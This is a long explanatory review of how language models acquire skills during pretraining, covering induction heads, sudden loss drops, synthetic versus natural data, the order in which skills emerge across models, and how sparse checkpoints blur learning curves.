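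The prefix-matching score measures one head on one kind of test, so averaging over other skills can't hide a jump in it. If the score rises slowly, the head itself is forming slowly, which is a different kind of blurring from the kind averaging causes.

The toy model predicts only part of this. It predicts that when a skill comes up less often, the rise becomes flatter, which happened, and also starts later, which the experiment did not clearly show. The experiment may have missed a modest delay, since it had only a few settings and the starting points did tend to be later. Even if the start doesn't move, a flatter rise reaches its midpoint later, so the learning time as defined here increases.

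Both the number of repeats and their reliability matter. In a further experiment, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the word-pair statistics of web pages and controlled two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In "Zora Quill sat down. Zora", the second "Zora" adds to the frequency, and it adds to the reliability only if "Quill" comes next. After training 60 models, they fitted a boundary between settings where induction heads form and settings where they don't:

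reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

If half of all tokens are repeats, the same continuation has to follow a repeated token about 20% of the time for induction heads to form. This threshold rises to 37% if a tenth of tokens are repeats, and to 89% if only a hundredth are. Ordinary text in long contexts is well above the threshold, which helps explain why induction heads appear so dependably in language models.

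But repeats alone aren't enough. The researchers also used artificial languages in which each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the added repeats. Even when the repeats were most frequent and most reliable, no head learned to attend to the right position.

Context size also has opposite effects in natural and synthetic data. Muşat and colleagues prove that on their synthetic task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the wait. In natural text, doubling it shortens the wait by 35%. This is probably because the synthetic task has one answer per sequence, so a longer context only adds wrong positions to search. In natural text, it also adds repeats and predictions to learn from, which seem to outweigh the harder search.

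### A second visible drop: grammar in BERT

A developmental stage also stays visible in BERT, an older type of language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides of them. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on Wikipedia and books with three random seeds. Each time, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000.

Two transitions occurred during this drop. First, some attention heads began to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between "ugly" and "nests" in "ugly nests". The researchers measured this by how often the best head for each relation picked out the right word, and this rate rose sharply and levelled off while the loss was still falling. Then the model began to get better at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones like "These patients do respect himself".

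Both changes remained abrupt when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous scores, and when they plotted the changes against the distance the weights had moved instead of the number of steps. Learning rate warmup had ended by step 10,000, so it can't explain the drop either.

To test whether the grammatical attention mattered, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for attention between grammatically related words. When they applied the penalty throughout training, neither transition clearly appeared. After 100,000 steps, the loss was 2.02, compared with 1.77 without the penalty, and accuracy on the grammar test was 67% instead of 74%. This is good evidence that the model needs this kind of attention, or something closely tied to it, to learn grammar in the usual way.

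But more grammatical attention isn't always better. When the researchers rewarded it, the loss rose to 2.39 and the grammar score stayed at 74%. When they penalised it for only the first 3,000 steps, the loss was 1.75, slightly better than normal, though this advantage faded with longer training. When they kept the penalty for much longer, the sudden rise in grammatical attention never came, even after they removed the penalty.

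An appendix to the same study directly illustrates the averaging argument. The researchers took short stretches of text of various lengths, hid one word in each, and tracked how well each model predicted it. In normal BERT, predictions improved suddenly at every length at about the same time, and the loss dropped steeply. In the model with the penalty, predictions improved suddenly for the longest stretches first and then for shorter and shorter ones, while the loss on ordinary validation text fell smoothly. Similar transitions seem to have produced a visible drop when they coincided and a smooth curve when they were spread out.

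The comparison is imperfect because the normal model changed later in training, when there were fewer checkpoints, so its transitions may only look simultaneous. The smooth curve also comes from a model whose training the researchers had altered.

### What induction heads turned out to do

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. Later work has narrowed this claim, mainly because "in-context learning" has two meanings. Olsson and colleagues used the term to mean that a model's predictions get better later in a text. Most people now use it to mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

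Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on tasks with ten examples each, and measured the change in accuracy from disabling each type of head. Disabling either type reduced accuracy, but some heads score highly as both types. When they left the strongest function-vector heads intact, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy no more than disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

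On the older measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than the other type in the larger models, though their lead shrank as the models grew. In the smallest model, the two types of head were about equally important for few-shot learning. So the original finding about small models may well be right, but it doesn't extend to few-shot learning in large models.

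Copying also involves more than one kind of head. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports that heads that copy whole words by meaning, and can help translate them, work alongside heads that copy token by token. Disabling the token-level heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

The two types of head in Yin and Steinhardt's study also develop differently. In the Pythia models, induction scores rose sharply at around step 1,000, then levelled off or declined slightly. The formula's figure of 390 marks the start of this rise, which Yin and Steinhardt could time only roughly because they looked at just eight checkpoints. Function-vector scores began to rise at around step 16,000 and grew gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared and kept improving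 gradually through the rest of training. The bump in the loss therefore marks the start of copying, while most of the growth in few-shot learning comes later and produces no comparable bump.

Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them as they began to implement function vectors. They saw no heads change in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. They propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

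## How synthetic tasks compare with natural text

Much of the evidence on how induction heads form comes from synthetic tasks, whose data follow a known rule. Stages of learning usually look clearer on such tasks than on natural text. There are four main differences:

- Nothing else is improving in the background, so even a small drop in loss stands out.
- The researchers wrote the rule, so they know what there is to learn.
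- There are few other skills to compete with, or help, the one under study.
- The skills often come up equally often.

The flat background and known rule in a synthetic task make stages easier to see without changing how the model learns. Having few other skills to learn and equal frequencies does change the learning, and can sharpen a stage, merge it with others or remove it.

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) trains a transformer to predict the last token of sentences from an invented grammar. The grammar has eight symbols, and each symbol expands into two or three others, three levels deep. Because these rules are known, Parley can calculate the loss that each prediction strategy should produce. Guessing at random gives a loss of ln 8, or 2.08. If the model uses only the two tokens before the last and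 can't tell whether the final group has two or three symbols, the loss should be about 1.21. If it can tell, the loss should be about 0.69.

On the synthetic task, the measured loss plateaued close to the values calculated in advance, and simple classifiers showed that the model had begun to represent the hidden part of the sentence structure that each new stage required. For natural text, nobody can calculate in advance how far the loss on "Poland" should fall when a language model learns that a country's name comes next.

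### Other tasks can shorten a plateau

Training on one task at a time may make plateaus longer than they would be in a mixture. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, trained transformers to work out a hidden function from examples in the context. In linear regression, for instance, the output is a weighted sum of ten inputs, and the weights are new in every sequence. In sparse parity, it is the product of two of the ten inputs, each of which is 1 or −1. The researchers trained models on each task alone and on six tasks together:

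| Task | Plateau ends, alone | Learning complete, alone | Plateau ends, six tasks | Learning complete, six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 35,600 | 41,100 | 1,900 | 2,400 |
| Quadratic regression | 17,100 | 19,200 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| Sparse parity | over 1,000,000 | – | 2,300 | 3,000 |

Each task supplied only a sixth of every batch in the mixture, so the model left its plateau on linear regression after about 110 times fewer linear regression examples than when it trained on that task alone.

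Training on the mixture also makes learning look less sudden, because it shortens the plateau but not the transition that follows. When the model trained on quadratic regression alone, it spent 17,100 steps on the plateau and then learned the task in 2,100. In the mixture, the plateau and the transition each took 2,400 steps.

Kim and colleagues attribute the faster learning to structure that the tasks share. Adding these tasks to one based on random automata (simple machines that generate strings) shortened their plateaus but not the automata task's. Still, if the varied tasks in natural text help one another in the same way, a language model may not have a plateau as long as the one seen when a synthetic task is learned alone.

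### Why skills can fall like dominoes

Learning one task can also delay learning another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network with Adam on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, whereas it would have taken ten times as long if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. But it began to improve quickly only after the network had finished learning the common one.

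They call this the domino effect. It also occurs between equally common tasks when one depends on others. For example, the network learned the parity of four bits only after it had learned the parity of each pair.

The effect of unequal frequency is easiest to understand with sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. Until the network has learned the common task, that task has the larger gradient for nearly every weight, so it determines which way nearly every weight moves. The rare task has little influence until the common task's gradient has almost vanished.

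Liu and colleagues turn this into a simple equation. If uᵢ is the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn, and pᵢ is how often the skill comes up, then

duᵢ/dt = −η · pᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + N₀)

where η sets the overall speed and N₀ represents updates wasted on noise. It follows that uᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is the same for every skill at any given time. If one skill is nine times as common as another, the rarer one is only 23% learned when the common one is 90% learned.

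But if frequency is inversely proportional to rank, as it roughly is for words, the tenth and eleventh skills differ in frequency by only 10%. By the time the network has half learned the tenth, it has learned 47% of the eleventh, so the two transitions almost completely overlap. In their simulations, too, clearly sequential transitions appeared only when frequencies fell steeply from one skill to the next, and only for the first few skills. The other learning curves were smoother.

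In the extreme case, where each skill is far rarer than the one before, the network learns them one at a time and takes equally long over each. This might explain why Wang and colleagues found that late transitions in natural text are no wider than early ones, which the two-part toy model can't explain. It would also produce a heavy-tailed spectrum of learning times, since later skills affect fewer tokens. But the frequencies of real skills probably don't fall steeply enough for this.

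The effect also depends on the optimiser. When Liu and colleagues simulated two independent skills with plain gradient descent, the rarer skill's learning time grew in proportion to its rarity. With sign descent, the rarer skill's learning time levelled off at twice that of the common skill, and Adam's results fell in between.

### A simpler solution can create a stage

Sometimes the competition comes from an easier way of doing the same task. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Each sequence came from a new chain, so the model had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

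Suppose that in one long sequence, A is followed by another A 95% of the time, and B by another B 85% of the time. A then makes up three quarters of the sequence. Three strategies give these losses:

- Treating both symbols as equally likely: 0.69
- Counting single symbols and always giving A a probability of 0.75: 0.56
- Counting which symbol follows which: 0.25

The models went through these strategies in order. Their loss fell quickly to the level expected from using single-symbol counts, improved only slightly for a long time, and then fell quickly again to almost the best possible value. During the plateau, their predictions were closest to those of the single-symbol strategy. The second drop happened as the models formed a kind of induction head that counts pairs.

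Edelman and colleagues tested whether the intermediate strategy helped by training other models on chains in which single-symbol counts are useless. These models learned to count pairs much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. So the simpler strategy had probably delayed the better one, and the middle stage existed because single-symbol counts helped models predict the original chains.

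*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) gives a mathematical explanation for such plateaus. Strategies that use too little context are near stationary points of the loss, so the gradient there is almost zero and training moves away slowly. The proof holds in the limit of very large weights and very long sequences.

When Edelman and colleagues made each symbol depend on the previous two, they found four stages instead of three. Natural text has many more partial solutions, and models trained on it show a similar progression. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the predictions of 1,418 saved models with word statistics from their training data. The predictions first tracked the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of longer and longer sequences.

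The resemblance is only partial. Michaelov and colleagues found successive peaks in a correlation, which don't imply plateaus in the loss. The statistics they used also describe the whole training set, whereas the Markov-chain models had to count symbols within each input sequence.

### Gradual learning on synthetic data

Stages can blur without natural text. For *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences of 200 facts such as "kb = i". The letters stand for elements of mathematical groups, such as the hours on a clock face under addition. The letters' meanings change from one sequence to the next, so the model has to work out the relations from earlier facts in the same sequence.

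The models learned in the same order in repeated runs:

1. The loss dropped sharply as they learned where the equals signs and commas go.
2. They learned which letters belong to the same group, and began to favour the two letters in the question as answers.
3. The loss dropped sharply again as they learned to copy the answer from an earlier statement of the same fact, and then from the reversed fact ("bk" for "kb").
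4. They gradually got better at two further skills, identity and cancellation, at about the same time.
5. They began to combine several facts into a new one, but reached only about 60% accuracy on sequences that require this.

Identity means recognising a letter that leaves others unchanged. If "mk = k" appears, m must be such a letter, so "mp" equals p. Cancellation means ruling out answers. If "kb = i", k combined with any letter other than b can't be i.

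Todd and colleagues suggest that the two skills improve together because both build on copying and involve lowering the probability of wrong letters. The model already had part of the identity skill. It favoured both letters in the question, which gave about 50% accuracy on identity questions, and then had to learn which one to reject. The two-part toy model has no plateau when only one part of a skill is missing, so reusing earlier parts could explain the gradual improvement.

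The researchers tested each skill on sequences built for it, so averaging over different skills can't explain the gradual improvement. But "gradual" may be relative here, because they also measured accuracy on all questions that copying can't answer and describe that rise as abrupt.

Even if the model had learned identity and cancellation suddenly, the change would have been hard to see in the loss. The two kinds of copying are enough to answer about 80% of the questions in the training data, and identity and cancellation together account for only another 7%.

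### Three ways to compare two countries

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of synthetic and natural data. The researchers followed one task, judging which of two things is larger, in small models whose training data they controlled and in large models trained on natural text. For instance, a model might have to say whether France or Brazil has the greater area.

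A model could answer in three ways. It could choose the name that appeared more often in its training text, which is France. The text used to train the large models contains 212 million mentions of France and 67 million of Brazil. It could also always choose the first name, or always the last. Or it could use learned information about the two countries' areas and correctly answer Brazil.

To find out which strategy a model was using, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to its choices at each checkpoint. The regression had three inputs: the ratio of how often the two names had appeared so far, the ratio of their true areas, and a constant that captures a preference for one position. They removed each input in turn and measured how much worse the regression predicted the model's choices. The "dominant phase" at a checkpoint is the strategy whose input causes the largest loss of accuracy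 when removed.

This definition makes boundaries look sharper than they may be. One input always matters most, so there is a dominant phase even when none of the inputs matters much. If one strategy slowly fades while another slowly grows, the dominant phase still switches at a single checkpoint. The inputs also overlap because larger countries tend to get more mentions, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. Each input can therefore partly stand in for the other, so removing either one understates its importance.

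The small models had 163 million parameters and trained for 7,560 steps, two passes through about a billion tokens. Most of this was natural text, and the rest was correct comparisons in the same wording as the test. In all four conditions, the importance of frequency was greatest at step 200, the first checkpoint after training began, and faded by step 1,000. What came next depended on the share of task data:

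| Share of task data | Position phase | Correct algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | lasts to the end | never |
| 0.01% | lasts to the end | never |
| 0.1% | short | from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | none | within the first 1,000 steps |

All three phases appeared only with 0.1% task data. With less, the model never got past the position heuristic, and with more, it went straight from frequency to the correct algorithm. The same skill in the same kind of model can therefore seem to have two stages or three, depending on how often the task appears in the training data.

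Memorising the answers to particular pairs doesn't explain the last phase, at least with 1% task data. In a separate run, the researchers left a fifth of the country pairs out of the comparisons, and the true areas became about as important for the omitted pairs as for the others.

They also changed how often each country appeared, while keeping the share of task data at 0.1%. In ordinary text, a few countries get most of the mentions. When the researchers selected natural text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker. When they balanced the countries in the task data as well, the phase almost vanished. The correct algorithm also appeared earliest and had its strongest influence in this setting.

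This is good evidence that unequal frequencies cause the early phase, though selecting different text also changes the topics. For comparisons of people's birth years, the task data mattered most. Chan and colleagues suggest this is because natural text rarely mentions most people.

### When a skill never arrives

The models with 0.01% task data may simply have needed more training. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, they would have reached the correct algorithm at about step 25,000, which is more than three times as long as the run lasted.

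*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility on another task with much longer training. The training data combined web text with biographies of invented people, each containing five facts. With 320,000 biographies, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing when the biographies made up 25% of the text or less, but accuracy rose steadily once their share passed 30%. At 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even after 512 billion tokens, when the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. These percentages are far higher than those in the country experiment, but the model had 1.6 million separate facts to store.

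Above a share of about 40%, the number of steps needed was inversely proportional to the share of biographies, as Michaud and colleagues assume for skills in general. Below 40%, the number of steps grew much faster as the share fell. At 25%, the model needed nearly three times as many steps as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher shares.

The explanation that Gu and colleagues propose is limited capacity. Suppose that the loss on web text falls with model size M as A · M^(−α). A little extra capacity then lowers the loss on web text by an amount proportional to M^(−(α+1)). Storing a fact lowers the loss in proportion to how often the fact comes up. A model that makes the best use of its capacity should store a fact only if its frequency exceeds a threshold, and

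threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

The measured exponent was 1.15 (the predicted value was 1.28), so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare.

Reducing the number of facts can therefore help a model learn. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers kept only 56% of them, so that each came up more often, accuracy rose to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was nearly zero.

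These thresholds appear when comparing separate training runs, rather than as stages within a single run. Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be less apparent in natural text because it mixes facts and skills with different thresholds. This is the same averaging argument as before, applied to model size instead of training time.

### From 163 million parameters to 32 billion

Chan and colleagues then applied the same regression to OLMo-2 models, whose training text had no added comparisons. Their accuracy at comparing countries by area was:

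| Model | First checkpoint | About 500 billion tokens | About 1 trillion tokens | End of first training stage | Correct algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 60% | 45% | 46% | 61% | never |
| 7B | 65% | 64% | 62% | 65% | never |
| 13B | 67% | 72% | 68% | 74% | from about 1 trillion tokens |
| 32B | 56% | 78% | 80% | 85% | from about 400 billion tokens |

Accuracy alone would hide some of the phases. The 13B model scored 67% at its first checkpoint, when it was mostly choosing the more frequent name, and 68% at about a trillion tokens, when it was switching to the correct algorithm. The more frequent name is often the right answer because larger countries tend to get more mentions.

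The order of the phases carried over best. In all four models, the frequency phase came before the position phase, and the two models that learned the task did so after both. The researchers also tested the 32B model on nine kinds of comparison, such as the founding years of universities, and asked for both the larger and the smaller item in each. Frequency was dominant at the first checkpoint in 15 of these 18 variants, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item. The more frequent name is usually wrong when the question asks for the smaller item, so early knowledge of the right answer can't explain the result. Later phases mostly followed the same order, although some comparisons skipped a phase.

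The first public checkpoints come after billions of tokens, so Chan and colleagues retrained the 1B model for its first 1,000 steps. In seven of the nine comparisons, frequency was dominant at every checkpoint from step 200 onwards. In the other two, the true values were dominant, but probably only because of noise, since the model does badly on those comparisons even at the end of training. At one checkpoint, the true values counted as dominant even though removing them lowered the regression's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

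The larger models didn't go through the phases at the same point in training as the small one. With 0.1% task data, the small model began to use the correct algorithm after about 0.7 billion tokens, a third of the way through its run. The 13B model did so a fifth of the way through its run, and the 32B model did so 8% of the way through, after 400 billion tokens.

Not every model went through every phase, either. The 1B and 7B models stayed with the position heuristic, like the small models that had too little task data. A capacity threshold like the one Gu and colleagues describe could explain this, but the evidence at this scale isn't causal. Chan and colleagues didn't change the large models' training data, and the 13B and 32B models also trained with larger batches than the 1B and 7B models.

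Pretraining on natural text also lacks the sharp drops seen in some synthetic tasks. In the 32B model, accuracy rose from 60% at 200 billion tokens to 69% at 300 billion, 73% at 400 billion, 78% at 500 billion and 82% at 700 billion. Even in the small model with 0.1% task data, the influence of the correct algorithm grew steadily from about step 2,500 to the end of training.

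## The order in which skills appear, as a signal in behaviour

Chan and colleagues found that the order of the phases carried over from small models to large ones better than their timing did. Order persists more easily than distinct steps because we only have to know which of two skills reaches a given level first, and we can tell that even if both improve gradually. A logarithmic time axis would change the shapes of both curves but not their order.

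However, the choice of threshold can change the order in which skills appear when their learning curves cross. Suppose one skill improves steadily from 0 to 100% over a trillion tokens, and another goes from 0 to 100% between 400 and 600 billion. The slow skill reaches a 20% threshold first, at 200 billion tokens against 440 billion, but reaches an 80% threshold second, at 800 billion against 560 billion.

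### One order in ten models

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu and colleagues propose that models learn skills in a stable order, with simple skills coming before the skills that combine them, even though nobody arranged the training text that way. They call this an implicit curriculum. Of their 91 tasks, 53 are simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or translating "hello" into French. The other 38 are composites that chain simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating "hola" into English and spelling the answer backwards ("olleh").

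The comparison covered ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. A task's emergence time was the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed 80%. The rank correlation between two models is 1 if they learn the tasks in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Across the 45 pairs of models, it averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and simple questions about pronouns came first, followed by changing the case of letters, then word forms, then translation. Harder tasks and many composite tasks came last. Two 7-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.87 even though their training data was very different, with one trained with a focus on code.

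Many of the tasks have only 10 to 30 test questions, so one lucky score could make a skill seem to emerge earlier than it did. But the average was still 0.79 when the researchers required a score of 80% at three checkpoints in a row, and 0.86 with a threshold of 50%.

The agreement was much weaker with relative thresholds, which are set as a fraction of the model's own best score on each task. The average correlation was 0.53 with a threshold of half the best score and 0.50 with a threshold of 80%. Between the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the correlation fell from 0.72 with an absolute threshold of 50% to 0.09 with a threshold of half the best score.

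Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds mislead because a weak model can pass them while still performing badly. If its best score on a task is 10%, it passes the halfway mark at 5%. In their view, an absolute threshold better captures when a model can do the task, and models reach these points in the same order.

### Whether shared difficulty explains the agreement

An absolute threshold can also produce an order where there is none. Suppose that a model learns every task on the same timetable, and the tasks differ only in how well it ends up doing them:

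accuracy on task i at time t = Aᵢ · r(t)

If accuracy on each task rises linearly from zero to its final value over a trillion tokens, a task that ends at 100% passes an 80% threshold after 800 billion tokens, one that ends at 90% passes it after 889 billion, and one that ends at 70% never does. The tasks appear to emerge in sequence although the model learns them all at once. The order would be the same for any two models whose final accuracies rank the tasks the same way. If the threshold were instead a fixed fraction of each task's final accuracy, all the tasks would pass it at the same time.

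Tasks that a model never learns add to the agreement. Liu and colleagues put them all in joint last place. Suppose that two models fail to learn the same share q of a large set of tasks, and that the correlation among the remaining tasks is r. The overall rank correlation is then

ρ = (3q + r(1 − q)²) / (3q + (1 − q)²)

If both models fail to learn the same third of the tasks, ρ is 0.69 even when the orders in which they learn the rest are unrelated. If those orders have a correlation r of 0.5, ρ is 0.85. Relative thresholds remove most of this effect, because any task on which a model ever scores above zero gets an emergence time. The drop from about 0.8 to about 0.5 could therefore come partly from unlearned tasks no longer being tied for last place. The size of this effect depends on how many tasks each pair of models left unlearned, which should be large for weak models with a threshold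 of 80%. Recalculating the correlations using only the tasks that both models learn would settle this.

A relative threshold can give a consistent order when the comparison leaves out unlearned tasks. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of the small language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and tested whether they preferred correct sentences to incorrect ones. Every copy ended above chance on 64 of the tests, which were then ranked by how long each copy took to reach 90% of its final accuracy. The average correlation between the copies' rankings was 0.74. But the copies differed only in their random seeds, so they should agree more than models of different sizes and families.

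A task's difficulty can depend on the dataset it appears in. *Let's Agree to Agree*, an early study of image and text classifiers, found that different architectures learn examples in the same order, but that the same example can be easy in one dataset and hard in another. The order of the training data can matter too. According to *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020), networks trained on images in reverse order of difficulty learned the harder ones first.

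In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four language models with 254 million parameters on the same text, about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, but from different starting points. One started from random weights, and the other three had first trained on logical derivations, bracket patterns, or simple operations such as sorting. The logic-trained model reached an average accuracy of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text than the model with the random start, but skills still emerged in a similar order in the two models, with a correlation of 0.80.

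This suggests that the text and the tasks determine much of the order, whatever the model knew beforehand. But the evidence is limited, because each comparison used only 10 to 15 tasks and each starting point had only one full run. The lowest of the six correlations was 0.56, but it came from just 15 tasks, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

Some skills could appear late because they are rare in the training text, or because they need more steps of computation. We can't tell which from the order alone, even if it is reliable. Evanson and colleagues didn't separate these explanations. But when Chan and colleagues balanced how often countries appeared, an early phase almost vanished, so frequency accounts for at least some of the order.

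### Whether parts come before wholes

If skills build on one another, a composite task should emerge no earlier than its parts. Liu and colleagues found this in 54 of the 76 cases they counted. In the other 29%, the composite emerged too early, before one of its parts in 19 cases and before both in three. If the three tasks emerged in random order without ties, the composite would come last only a third of the time and first another third, so the observed order is far from random.

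A composite skill can appear after its parts even if the model can combine them from the start. A composite answer counts as correct only if every part of it is correct. If a model gets each of two operations right 85% of the time, independently of each other, it gets both right only 72% of the time. Each part therefore passes the 80% threshold before the composite does.

Ties also count in favour of the hypothesis, and so do composites that never emerge, since they can't come before their parts. Twelve of the 38 composites end with spelling a word backwards, and the models usually scored zero on these throughout training.

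Some of the exceptions may come from the design of the tests. All three composites that emerged before both their parts involve picking out a first letter. The simple version of that task gives the model a phrase, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites give it a single word, so the composites may be easier than their supposed part. Liu and colleagues point out that the dependencies describe how they built the tasks and may not match how a model does them.

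### Predicting one learning curve from others

Liu and colleagues also found traces of the order inside the models. For each task, they recorded the model's internal activations just before it answered and averaged them over the questions it got right, which gave a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the model is doing. They then left out one composite at a time and predicted its accuracy at each checkpoint from the other tasks' accuracies, giving the most weight to tasks with similar vectors.

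Across nine models, the average R² between the predicted and actual curves ranged from 0.68 to 0.84. For translating French into English capitals, R² reached 0.99 in one model, but for translating English into French capitals it was only 0.51.

This R² is a squared correlation, so a predicted curve with the right shape but half the right height would score 1. It's also a poor test of whether learning is abrupt, because a straight line that rises throughout training has an R² of 0.75 with a curve that jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through. Liu and colleagues smoothed the curves before comparing them, which would blur any jumps.

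The predicted curves were off in height by 7 to 20 percentage points on average, depending on the model, but by 19 to 32 points when the method could use only simple tasks. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from other composite tasks, some of which are very similar to the missing one. For instance, scores on translating English into Spanish in capital letters are a good guide to scores on the same task in French. The method also needs the other tasks' scores at the same checkpoint, so it can fill in a missing curve but can't forecast the rest of a run.

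### From word frequency to longer sequences

Separate tasks can show the order in which skills appear, but a stage in the sense used here involves the whole model. The closest behavioural evidence comes from Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, who studied how models predict words in ordinary sentences. Their 1,418 checkpoints include some from Pythia and GPT-2 models and some from 18 smaller models that they trained themselves. A third of these 18 models were transformers, and the rest used Mamba or RWKV, two designs that carry information forward in a running summary of the text.

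Michaelov and colleagues predicted the probability each model gave to a word from three quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding text. They describe three phases:

1. The weight on word frequency rises sharply to a peak. The weight on the five-word statistics stays around zero or falls slightly below it.
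2. The weight on frequency falls while the weight on the five-word statistics rises.
3. Both changes slow down and the weights begin to stabilise.

At the peak of the first phase, the three quantities together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions, measured on a logarithmic scale. The share then fell, most sharply in the largest models, but never below half.

Every model went through the phases in the same order, but at different times. Larger Pythia models generally went through them earlier than smaller ones, while the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes went through them later. The amount of text doesn't explain the difference between model families either. The models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, processed about half a million tokens per step, to Pythia's two million or so, but generally reached the phases in fewer steps.

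The boundaries between these phases aren't sharp. The first boundary is the top of a peak, which is a single point however broad the peak is. The second is the period when the changes slow down, which has no exact location.

Successive peaks can also come from steady change. Suppose a model moves at a constant rate from predicting with single-word frequencies to predicting with three-word statistics, and two-word statistics lie halfway between. The match with two-word statistics then peaks in the middle of the run, even though the model is changing at the same rate there as everywhere else. So the phases describe the model's predictions as a whole, but they could be parts of one continuous change.

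*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also describes three phases. It compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect word forms, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". In Pythia models, the preference for correct forms began to grow before 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. This middle phase therefore covers at least a tenfold increase in training, though it ends within about the first 3% of the run.

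They conclude that models learn word forms before word meanings, because the internal representations of words began to settle only well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. But they measured settling as similarity to the final checkpoint's representations. This similarity is highest at the end by definition, and it can keep rising while the representations are still changing, even if the model already knows what the words mean. The two measures therefore aren't directly comparable.

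### Checkpoints average over time

All of these studies measure a model only at intervals. The change between two checkpoints is the sum of the changes at every step between them, so dividing it by the number of steps gives an average rate. Averaging smooths a learning curve over time, just as the mean loss smooths over tokens.

Suppose a model's accuracy on a task follows an S-curve, rising from 10% to 90% within 1 billion tokens. At its steepest, the curve rises by 110 percentage points per billion tokens. With checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart, the measured rate can't exceed 5 points per billion, so the plotted curve's steepest slope would be at most 1/22 of the real one.

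If a rise takes 2 billion tokens and the checkpoints are 20 billion apart, there is only a 10% chance that even one of them lands within it. To tell a short jump from a slightly longer climb, we need at least two checkpoints within the rise. Evenly spaced checkpoints always provide two only if the rise lasts at least twice as long as the gap:

| Models | Gap between checkpoints (tokens) | Shortest rise certain to contain two |
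|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | about 20 billion | 40 billion |
| Pythia, after the early cluster | 2.1 billion | 4.2 billion |
| Cheng and colleagues | 0.39 billion | 0.79 billion |
| Aoyama and colleagues, after the first 0.1 billion tokens | 0.1 billion | 0.2 billion |

Forty billion tokens is 13% of a Pythia run and 4% of the first trillion tokens of an OLMo run. The limit may be higher for the longer runs, because Liu and colleagues used only about 20 checkpoints per model. If those were spread evenly over a trillion tokens, they would be 50 billion tokens apart, and a rise would have to last 100 billion tokens.

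Wide gaps between checkpoints distort the order of emergence much less. They round each emergence time up to the next checkpoint, which can turn a small difference into a tie but can't reverse the order of two steadily rising curves. With 91 tasks and about 20 checkpoints, four or five tasks share each checkpoint on average. A study with this spacing can rank early skills against late ones, but it can't rank skills that emerge close together or show how abruptly any skill emerged.

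The start of training is the hardest part to observe. Aoyama and colleagues couldn't use OLMo models to study induction heads because the first public checkpoint came at step 1,000, after 4 billion tokens, when the heads had probably already begun to form. Their formula supports this, since it predicts that the heads start to form after 1.0 to 1.2 billion tokens when each update uses 4 million tokens and contexts are 2,048 to 4,096 tokens long. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues had the same problem with Olmo 3, which has no public checkpoints near the point where the preference for correct word forms begins to grow.

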